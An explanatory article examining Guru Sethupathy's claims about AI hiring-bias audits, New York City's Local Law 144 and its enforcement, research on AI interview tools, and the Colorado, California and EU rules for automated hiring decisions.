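# Guru Sethupathy on AI bias audits, New York City's Local Law 144 and enterprise AI governance

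## From labour economics to auditing hiring software, up to 2023

Guru Sethupathy is an economist and entrepreneur who works on AI governance, the policies, roles, records, tests and monitoring through which an organisation controls its AI use. He is general manager for AI governance at Optro, an audit and risk software company. Optro, then called AuditBoard, bought his start-up, FairNow, in October 2025. FairNow launched in March 2023 with software that checks whether hiring algorithms favour some groups of applicants over others. New York City was about to enforce Local Law 144, which requires employers to have such algorithms independently audited, and Sethupathy has commented on that law and its successors ever since. He sells most of what he recommends, so his claims need checking against independent evidence.

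Sethupathy came to the subject through labour economics. According to the notes to *Analytics, AI and the Future of Work* (2017), an episode of the podcast The Gartner Talent Angle, he earned a computer science degree from Stanford, worked for some years in technology and investment banking, completed an economics doctorate at Columbia, and was an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins. He then advised companies on staffing at the consultancy McKinsey and served as chief economist of Opportunity@Work, a civic enterprise. At the bank Capital One he moved into people analytics, the use of data about staff and applicants to guide decisions on hiring, pay and promotion. *Guru Sethupathy*, a speaker page from SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, says he built that group to about 100 people in four and a half years.

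On The Chad and Cheese Podcast in March 2024, Sethupathy said that firms should not use some models even if they work. His example was models his teams had built to predict which individual employees would quit. He said that a manager who learns someone has a 70% chance of leaving has no good idea what to do next, and that staff who find out stop trusting the company.

FairNow's launch release, Sethupathy's *FairNow Emerges with Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Analytics Management Platform* (2023), described the market he meant to enter. According to the release, more than half of HR departments used predictive software, vendors supplied over 90% of it, and most HR heads did not know whether it was biased. The release gave no source for these figures.

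### The offshoring paper and the publication record

Sethupathy's main academic article, *Offshoring, wages, and employment* (2013), examined how US workers are affected when their employers can move work to Mexico more cheaply. Firms that offshore differ in other ways from firms that do not, so simply comparing their wages reveals little about the effect of offshoring. Sethupathy therefore used two events in Mexico that lowered the cost of offshoring there as a natural experiment. With firm-level data, he compared US firms that were likely to take advantage of the change with firms that were not.

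Domestic wages rose at the likely offshorers and fell at the others. He found no evidence that the likely offshorers cut more domestic jobs than their competitors did. His explanation is that offshoring makes a firm more productive and more profitable at its competitors' expense, and that the firm shares part of the gain with its remaining staff, which economists call rent-sharing.

*Why are American Workers getting Poorer?* (Ebenstein, Harrison and McMillan, 2015) found a worse outcome for workers by looking at occupations instead of employers. It linked offshoring to low-wage countries with falling wages for US workers. The two findings can both be true, because comparing firms shows which employers' staff gained relative to others, but not whether pay fell across a whole occupation. Sethupathy's later advice on AI, that employers can do without it "for a short time" and then cannot compete,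 echoes the 2013 paper.

Later biographies describe his research differently. The biography from the Conference Board, a business research group, credits him with academic papers on AI's effect on the workforce and on fairness in algorithmic and human systems. According to the HR Technology Conference's speaker page for a September 2025 event, he started his career researching AI and its implications for jobs. FairNow's launch release, which carries his byline, describes him as "published on the topic of AI and fairness in algorithms". None of the three sources names a paper.

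Sethupathy's publication record does not support the claim. His page on RePEc, a large bibliographic database for economics, lists the offshoring article, a review of a book on offshoring, and a working paper with Pravin Krishna on trade and inequality in India. None of these concerns AI or algorithmic bias. The database covers only economics, and his profile still places him at Columbia, so it could well be missing work that appeared elsewhere or later. The 2017 podcast notes, which describe research on how globalisation and technology change labour markets, match the list much better. The available evidence suggests that his authority on bias in software comes from running such systems inside a large employer rather than from publishing on them.

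### How auditors measure bias

US employment law recognises both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, in which a selection practice that is neutral on its face screens out one protected group more than another, even if nobody intends it. The World Economic Forum's *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (2021) gives cognitive ability tests as an example, because their results can differ sharply by race. An employer can defend such a test by showing that the job requires what it measures.

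The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates whom the tool passes. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool passes 80 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In this example, the women's ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The men's ratio is 1 because their rate is the highest.

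The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. If two more women had succeeded, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and there would have been no warning, so a few decisions can change the result when numbers are small. The ratio also doesn't measure how well qualified the candidates were or whether the tool picks good workers.

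Hiring has several stages, and software can introduce bias at any of them, so a good ratio at one stage does not guarantee a good ratio at the next. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2023 survey of the research, distinguishes sourcing, which finds candidates through advertisements and job recommendations, from screening, where employers narrow the pool with recorded video interviews, games, questionnaires and chatbots.

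### The case he made in October 2023

Sethupathy told the recruiting podcasters Chad Sowash and Joel Cheesman that people worry about biased software and forget that "humans are biased too" (Sowash, *The AI Guru Talks Regulations*, 2023). A 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies, cited in the World Economic Forum's article, supports his point. It found no change over 25 years in hiring discrimination against African Americans and only a modest decline for Latinos.

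Sowash then said that models get their bias from records of human behaviour and apply it to far more people than any recruiter could reach. Sethupathy agreed with both points. Cheesman mentioned Amazon, which had abandoned an experimental CV screener after the tool learned to mark down women.

Sethupathy added that a well-tested model spreads fairer decisions as fast as a bad one spreads unfair ones, so he disagreed with people who wanted to stop or pause AI. He did not say whom he meant. The best-known appeal of that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have affected hiring software. His argument is stronger against employers who were switching off their hiring tools, as he said some had begun to do in New York City and California.

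Sethupathy also argued that a model is easier to monitor than a staff of recruiters. He put this most clearly in the March 2024 interview: "It's easier to monitor a model than it is 50 humans." Among 50 recruiters, he explained, three are not entering their data and others have their own habits, whereas Capital One checked its models all the time. He conceded that bias in a single model also gives a plaintiff an easier target.

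Hiring software is easier to monitor for bias than a recruiter. An auditor can run thousands of CVs through a model, changing only the name on each, and repeat the test a month later. No recruiter would agree to that. But this helps applicants only if someone does the monitoring, and by FairNow's own account most heads of HR did not know whether their tools were biased.

Sethupathy uses "model" to mean an algorithm together with the data that trained it, so one algorithm trained on five datasets is five models, of which four may be sound and the fifth badly biased. He made this point when the hosts asked who is to blame if a vendor sells a clean product and the employer then feeds it bad data. His answer was partly commercial. FairNow had built synthetic test data, artificial candidate records that a vendor could run through its tool so that it could tell a customer the model was fine without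 knowing the customer's data. This seems to conflict with his definition, because if the customer's data make a new model, that model needs its own test even if the vendor's version passed.

### The trial he cited, and what followed it

Sethupathy cited a randomised trial that "just came out" as evidence that AI can attract applicants whom human interviewers put off. He said researchers told some applicants that humans would interview and assess them and told others that AI would, and more women "self-selected" into the AI group. He didn't give the study's title, but the most likely candidate is Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci's *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023). Its abstract was circulating in July 2023 through *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The abstract gives the same explanation he did, that women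 expect less bias from AI.

The details are in a later version with the same title, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024). Between November 2021 and February 2022, the researchers advertised a real web developer job on American job sites and received 726 applications, about three-quarters of them from men. They invited every applicant to type answers to the same five interview questions. The only difference was that a randomly chosen part of the group read that AI software would evaluate the answers, while the rest read that a hiring team would. The researchers then measured whether each applicant finished the interview.

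| What applicants read | Women who finished | Men who finished | Women's share of finished applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring team will evaluate you | 51.6% | 60.4% | 22% |
| AI will evaluate you | about 69% | about 48% | 29% |

Sethupathy's summary is right about the direction of the effect but misdescribes the experiment. Women were randomly assigned a message and decided only whether to continue; they did not choose between AI and a human. He also left out the men, whose completion rate fell by 13 percentage points while the women's rose by 18. Much of the change in the gender mix therefore came from men dropping out, and the difference in women's final share (29% against 22%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). An employer who took his advice might well get more women but would probably get fewer applicants overall.

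The explanation is also less certain than he made it sound. In a separate survey of 129 people in the American technology workforce, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI. Avery and colleagues call the evidence that this belief drove the result "suggestive". They also cite earlier surveys with contrary findings, including one by Zhang and Yencha (2022) in which women were among the groups that most strongly considered AI in hiring unfair.

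Their second experiment, which Sethupathy did not mention, supports his case more strongly because it gives direct evidence of human bias and of a tool that reduced it. The researchers recruited 507 people from the technology industry, most with hiring experience, to score the applicants out of 100. When the evaluators saw first names, they gave men 74.5 on average and women 71.6. When the names were hidden, the scores were equal. When the evaluators saw both the names and the software's score, the gap shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

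A larger follow-up then undercut the finding he had relied on. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three technology jobs in 2024 and drew 3,296 applicants. They asked most applicants to record answers alone, on audio or video, for later assessment by either AI or people. A control group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of those asked for a recording, 40% completed one. Men and women in the control group were equally likely to click, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recording. Whether AI or people would assess the recordings made no significant difference to the completion rate, and no difference to the gap between women and men.

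Telling applicants that AI would assess them brought in more women when they typed their answers, but not when they had to speak to a camera or microphone. The difference may be due to the format, or to the two years between the studies, during which ChatGPT appeared. Using AI therefore does not reliably lead more women to apply. An auditor who computes selection rates only from the candidates the tool scored will miss the women who quit before being scored.

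The 2026 study's scoring results favour Sethupathy's argument. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool assessed the same 1,019 interviews. Relative to the recruiters, the tool scored women about 0.19 standard deviations higher and Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants about 0.21 higher, and the share of women on its shortlists was more than 10 percentage points higher. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended heavily on each applicant's first answer, while the tool's did not, which supports his point about the 50 humans.

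This also complicates the idea that models simply inherit human prejudice. The tool was trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, yet its ratings of women differed from the human recruiters', perhaps partly because it used only transcripts. It also rated women a quarter of a standard deviation above men, and an auditor might reasonably ask whether that was unfair to men. The best defence of its scores is that they predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, as measured by new jobs, employment and seniority on LinkedIn. Those outcomes depend on other employers' decisions, which may also be biased.

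Software that reads CVs has a more troubling record. Avery and colleagues call the research on it mixed. They list Wilson and Caliskan (2025) and Carvajal and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which algorithms reproduced or amplified human bias. But they also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who ran past applications through several screening algorithms and found that the algorithms would have picked stronger candidates than the recruiters had. A favourable result for one interview tool is therefore not evidence about the CV screener that an employer runs before it.

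## New York City's bias audit law and his criticism of it, 2023 to 2026

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, four months after FairNow's launch. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets out the employer's duties, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations for the bias audit. Sethupathy thinks the law is badly designed. Much of his criticism is sound, although he has misdescribed which tools the law covers.

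### What the law requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), meaning software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test in any of three cases:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
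3. The employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose a recruiter combines a software score with an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if the score counts for 30% and the other two for 35% each.

The law covers early rejections as well as final choices. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific job and employees being considered for promotion, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. It exempts software that searches a CV database for people to invite, so it misses any bias at the sourcing stage.

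An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The audit need not cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must state how many of the people the tool assessed are of unknown sex or race.

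For tools that only score candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the highest share of any group. In the city's example, a hypothetical "culture fit" tool scores 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82.

The median may be far from the employer's cutoff. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0, but men hold all of the top 20 scores. An employer that interviews only the top 20 will meet no women. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, raised a related concern in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the web page for the draft rules. It warned that the measure could be misleading if scores clustered around two separate values.

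Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could still use the tool in the "culture fit" example, where white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, both far below four-fifths. Other discrimination laws still apply, and candidates keep their right to sue.

The employer must then post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

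### His verdict, and the scope he got wrong

Sethupathy's public comments on the law grew harsher over about five months. In October 2023 he told Sowash and Cheesman, "I don't love the law," and said he would have written it differently. He credited it with raising awareness, because companies were slowing down and preparing for other laws they expected. In February 2024 he told SHRM that the law combined a narrow scope, a "strange request" to publish results and very small fines, which he called "a perfect combination to elicit noncompliance." In March 2024 he said on The Chad and Cheese Podcast that the law had "no teeth."

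His experience at his own company, FairNow, gives some support to the point about awareness. In the March interview, he said more vendors than employers were approaching FairNow, because customers' questions about bias were slowing the vendors' sales. The New York law requires employers, not vendors, to get an audit, so employers had evidently begun passing the pressure on to vendors.

Sethupathy's account of the law's scope is wrong. He told SHRM that the law covers a tool used "to entirely automate a decision", and told the podcast that it applies only where the decision is "completely automated", so an employer can avoid it by putting a human in the loop. That is only the first of the three cases in the rules, and the other two can apply when a person makes the final decision. SHRM's article also wrongly described the law as limited to tools used without any human oversight. An employer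 who believed either account could easily break the law, for instance by having recruiters review a ranked list and mostly follow it.

Sethupathy's practical complaint is stronger. The employer decides how much weight the score gets, and outsiders can't see that weight. A company can say that its recruiters' opinions count as much as the software, and he is right that this would be hard to dispute. His mistake about the law's text also doesn't look self-serving, since FairNow sells audits and a narrower law would mean fewer customers.

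He also understated the fines. He told the podcast that the fine was $500, but that is the maximum for a first violation. Later violations cost between $500 and $1,500 each, and every day of using an unaudited tool is a new violation. Before any penalties for missing notices, an employer caught using one every day for a year would owe roughly $182,000 to $546,000, which a large company could afford.

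### Can published ratios mislead?

Sethupathy objected to publication, arguing that good audits need deeper analysis and that the public can misinterpret "raw impact ratios." In an invented example of how this could happen, an employer uses the same tool to fill two jobs, and the tool passes men and women at the same rate in each job.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
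| Job A | 120 of 300 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.0 |
| Job B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.62 |

The pooled ratio is 0.62 only because most of the women applied for job B, where the tool rejects nearly everyone, but it looks like strong evidence of bias against women. The rules permit this kind of pooling. An audit can also combine data from several employers, and the department adds no requirement that those employers used the tool to fill the same type of job.

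One person's score can also change the ratio sharply when a group is small. In the "culture fit" example, two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women scored above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If one more had done so, the ratio would have been 1.0. The four women made up 2.4% of the applicants, too large a share for the auditor to leave them out.

So he is right that a raw ratio can mislead, but it can also mislead in the employer's favour. Suppose the tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women for job C, and 20% of men and 10% of women for job D. Women do worse in both. If 300 women and 100 men apply for job C, and 100 women and 300 men for job D, the tool passes 32.5% of women and 27.5% of men overall. In the published summary, it would appear to favour women slightly.

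Publishing more detail would correct both errors. The city's requirements are a minimum, so auditors can add a table for each job or a note about small numbers. Employers already have to publish the number of applicants in each group, so a careful reader can see when a ratio is based on four people. Sethupathy's argument supports better summaries much more than keeping audits private.

There is also a case for publication. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from the research institute Data & Society, described the law as requiring employers to account openly for how their tools treat the actual population of job seekers. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM that most applicants don't know when software is assessing them and so can't complain about it. That matters because the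 city relies mainly on complaints. Schellmann did not think disclosure was enough, though. She too called the law "toothless," and pointed out that people who need a job will rarely walk away because of a notice.

Publication discourages compliance, as Sethupathy said it would. Amanda Blair, an employment lawyer at Fisher Phillips, told SHRM that employers open themselves up to scrutiny when they disclose, so some prefer to wait and see how the city enforces the law.

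### How many employers complied, and what the city did

Researchers at Cornell University examined 391 employers and, by January 2024, had found 18 posted audits and 13 posted notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer without a posted audit may use no hiring algorithm or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the study attributed the low numbers partly to employers' broad discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. It also found that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, which makes an audit difficult. The discretion is consistent with Sethupathy's complaint about scope, but a count of missing web pages can't show how much of the shortfall came from scope,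 publication or fines.

The strongest evidence about enforcement is a December 2025 audit by the office of the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. It covered the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective."

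The state auditors did not prove these potential violations, which concerned basic matters. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits. The city's review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had posted nothing.

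The city received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026), but this does not show that employers were following the law. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt recount that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it mostly to handling complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better tracking of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. These refusals weaken its claim about non-compliance, because an agency that mostly waits for complaints, and whose helpline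 loses most of them, wouldn't see widespread non-compliance if it existed. Sethupathy's "no teeth" was a fair description of these two years, but weak detection explains the lack of enforcement better than the size of the fine does.

The city became more aggressive in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A council bill from May would create an office with an online complaint portal, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders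 a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes make penalties more likely, but hiring tools will compete for the department's attention with Levine's other early priorities, which include personalised pricing, junk fees and subscriptions.

### Why trust an auditor whom the client pays?

In October 2023, Cheesman asked Sethupathy whether auditors had a government stamp or "a little badge from the Boy Scouts." Sethupathy admitted that no official approval existed and that the barriers to entry were "not that high." The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Its rules exclude anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, anyone employed by the vendor or employer, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. They don't exclude auditors paid by the company they audit.

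Sethupathy gave three reasons for trust: a bad audit would hurt FairNow's reputation, he had done this work "for decades", and clients could rely on an outside standard, ISO/IEC 42001, instead of on FairNow.

The argument from reputation holds only if someone discovers the bad audits. The client has little reason to look for faults in a favourable result, and the city found one problem where the state found at least 17. A lenient auditor could have gone unnoticed for years and attracted clients by being lenient. In January 2023, a member of the public identified only as Chris had raised this risk in a comment on the department's draft rules. Chris wrote that auditors might favour large clients and that the city should regulate them as other industries regulate their auditors.

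"Decades" is also an overstatement, since earlier in the same interview he dated his interest in AI and human capital to the last 15 years. The standard was unpublished when he cited it. It covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate wouldn't show whether a particular tool passes women at a lower rate than men. He also proposed that FairNow build the standard into its product and check clients against it, so clients would still have to trust FairNow.

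FairNow has a further conflict because it also sells governance software. If it audits a vendor that subscribes to that software and the result is unfavourable, it could lose the subscription as well as the next audit. The city's rules don't specify whether such a contract counts as a material financial interest. A stricter rule could bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, or require someone other than the client to choose the auditor.

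### What synthetic test data can and cannot show

Sethupathy told Sowash that FairNow's synthetic candidate records were valid under the New York law, which he said allows another dataset when historical data are unavailable "for a variety of reasons." The rules are narrower and allow other data, called test data, only when there are too few historical records from the tool's real use for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and where they came from.

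A new customer with no records can therefore rely on a synthetic test, but an employer with three years of sufficient data can't, and the city gives a nearly identical case as an example. This means a vendor can't satisfy the law for every customer by giving them all the same clean synthetic result.

Under the exception, the auditor decides when real data are too few and what to use instead, because the department sets no standard for test data and no threshold for statistical significance. Employers that never recorded applicants' race or sex may also use the exception, since the city forbids auditors from guessing those details.

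Synthetic records do have advantages. An auditor can give men and women identical qualifications and have them apply for one job at a time, which avoids the false alarm in the pooled example. The auditor can also create enough records for groups that rarely appear in real data.

But the result depends on what the auditor puts into the records. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history and passes half of the rest. If 10% of both men and women in the synthetic data have gaps, the tool passes 45% of each and the ratio is 1.0. If 10% of the men and 30% of the women among real applicants have gaps, the tool passes 45% of the men and 35% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.78. The synthetic test would then miss the kind of disparate impact that the law requires auditors to measure.

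FairNow's dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether its imaginary candidates resemble real ones. A synthetic test is reasonable before a tool's first use, but once the employer has enough records of its own, only those records can show how the tool treats actual applicants.

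## Colorado, other states and the European Union, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Sethupathy predicted how other lawmakers would depart from New York City's approach. "Look for a risk management approach, not so much focused on outcomes," he told SHRM. He meant that companies would need internal policies, controls, testing and continuous monitoring instead of published results. His model was the European Union, where fines are large and companies don't have to publish their audits. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months earlier, so he was predicting mainly what American states would do. Colorado passed almost exactly the kind of law he had described, but repealed it before it took effect.

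### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed later that year, applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make, or weigh substantially in, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. FairNow's *What is the Colorado AI Act?*, an unsigned company guide, sets out the duties. Vendors and employers alike had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by the system. An employer with a CV screener would also have had to:

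- run a risk management programme and review it regularly;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any significant change to the tool;
- tell applicants about the tool;
- describe on its website which high-risk systems it used and how it managed their risks.

Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act. A company accused of breaking it had a possible defence if it followed a recognised framework, such as an ISO standard or the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. According to FairNow's fuller explanation, the company must also have found and fixed the violation, though FairNow's opening summary implies that following a framework was enough. Following a framework would therefore not have protected an employer that never noticed its tool was screening out women.

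All this closely matched Sethupathy's forecast. It also matched FairNow's product list, since the guide's first three steps are to build an AI inventory, invest in AI governance tools and automate audits. The guide is careless in places. Some of its advice concerns the "AI Policy Act", which is Utah's law, and the start date it gives, February 1, 2026, is wrong because Colorado later moved it. The guide is unsigned, so it is evidence of FairNow's position, not Sethupathy's. When Sethupathy mentioned Colorado in his March 2024 interview on The Chad and Cheese Podcast, he meant a separate rule for insurers.

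### Repeal before the start date

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators failed to agree in their regular 2025 session and, in a special session, only delayed the act's start to June 2026. In October 2025, Polis set up a working group, which published a replacement proposal in mid-March 2026.

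In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the 2024 act. The US Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. The department argued that the act's provisions on diversity sorted people by protected characteristics and so violated equal protection. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement.

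Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The law repeals the 2024 provisions and enacts new ones, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Colorado legislators adopted the working group's March proposal nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so neither the April lawsuit nor the EU's decision in May 2026 to delay its own AI act can have had much influence on the new act's content. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) presents the act as the legislature's response to the lawsuit, which may well have hurried the vote. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes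 the act to wider worries about overregulation, and cites federal pressure on state AI laws and the EU's delay.

### What Colorado requires from January 2027

The new act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, the start date given in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Until then, Colorado employers that use hiring software must follow ordinary discrimination law but no state AI act. The enforcement pause that Mills (2026) attributed to xAI's suit in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* concerned the 2024 act.

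The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking candidates. This test is much broader than New York City's. A software score that carries slightly less weight than the interview can fall outside the New York law but inside Colorado's. Employers therefore can't avoid the Colorado act by putting a human in the loop, the loophole Sethupathy complained about, if the score still influences the result. The act exempts advertising and search, so it may not cover bias in how employers find candidates.

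The vendor must tell the employer what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it is known to fail, and how to monitor it and review its output. It must also report significant updates. The employer must post a notice before using the tool. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to request more information, including the tool's name, its vendor and the types of personal data the tool used. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must have training, the authority to overrule the tool and access to the underlying evidence, and may not default to the tool's output.

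Colorado legislators removed the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon approve of the removal of "AI-governance requirements", while EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), regrets the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements." Sethupathy was right that Colorado would not make employers publish audit results, but wrong about what it would require instead. Legislators dropped most of the internal governance requirements and kept explanations and appeals for individual applicants.

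That choice solves one of New York's problems, since rejected applicants will at least learn that software was involved. It leaves a bigger problem, because the act doesn't require anyone to find out whether a tool rejects women more often than men. A woman who asks for a human review may get her own rejection reversed, but she can't tell from it how the tool treats women overall.

Enforcement may also be limited. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a curable problem, unless the company broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 fiscal year the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that a regulator of that size will find few violations on its own.

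The details were still unsettled in the autumn. The attorney general's office filed draft rules in August, revised them in October and held a hearing on October 26. According to Ogletree Deakins (2026), the office asked for views on when a tool "materially influences" a decision and on how to divide duties when an employer relies on a vendor's software. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement is not binding. The objection is fair, and applicants could raise it too.

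### One employer, many laws

Sethupathy has mixed feelings about leaving AI law to the states. In October 2023 he told Sowash he liked that California, New York and Illinois could each try something and everyone could see what works. But he said "your head is gonna explode" if you are a national employer facing 20 different laws.

The confusion is also good for FairNow's business, as Sowash pointed out to Sethupathy. In March 2024 Sethupathy compared the situation to state taxes, which support an industry of specialists. He described keeping track of the laws as a big part of what FairNow sells, and said that 50 laws and 50 models make 2,500 combinations. That figure is a sales pitch and is too high, because it assumes that every law applies to every model. A hiring law, for example, doesn't apply to a chatbot that answers questions about holiday allowance.

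Even so, the laws that do apply to a hiring tool differ a great deal. California's new rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, start on the same day as Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two. Suppose a recruiter reads a software ranking and then chooses whom to interview:

| | New York City | Colorado | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
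| Start | July 2023 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Is the ranking covered? | Yes, if it outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter | Yes, if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | No, if the recruiter understands it, weighs other information and has authority to decide differently |
| Main duties | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice | Notice, explanation of a rejection, human review | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

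Sethupathy mistakenly described the New York law as covering only completely automated decisions, but that description nearly fits California's privacy rules. Under those rules, a tool is out of scope if a human is involved in the decision and does more than click "approve". The rules also don't cover most small businesses, while Colorado's act has no size limit.

An exception in California's privacy regulations gives employers a reason to test for bias. They needn't offer the opt-out or appeal if the tool only assesses whether someone can do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination. An employer who relies on the exception will want evidence that the tool meets those conditions. The regulations also require a risk assessment for this kind of use, and that requirement is closer to what Sethupathy forecast than anything left in Colorado.

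Illinois's 2019 law on AI analysis of video interviews is simpler. Employers must disclose the AI and get the applicant's consent before using it. Hilke Schellmann, the journalism professor who criticised the New York law, told SHRM that the Illinois law has the same weakness.

The argument that states can serve as laboratories has held up less well than the complaint about complexity. Colorado ended its experiment with the 2024 act before any employer had to complete an impact assessment, so nobody knows whether the act would have reduced discrimination or merely produced paperwork. In 2023 Sethupathy expected the federal government to set general guardrails and the states to pass specific laws. He did not foresee that by 2026 the Justice Department would be in court trying to strike down one of those state laws.

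### The European rules, now due in December 2027

The EU AI Act still follows the approach he favoured. It classifies AI used in recruitment as high-risk and puts most of the duties on the vendor, which it calls the provider. A company that sells a CV screener in the EU must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, document how the tool works, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The company must also complete a formal assessment before putting the tool on the market.

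The employer, or deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs, and inform workers and applicants. An employer can also take on the vendor's duties. According to Proskauer's *EU's AI Act*, the act treats an organisation as a provider if it commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name.

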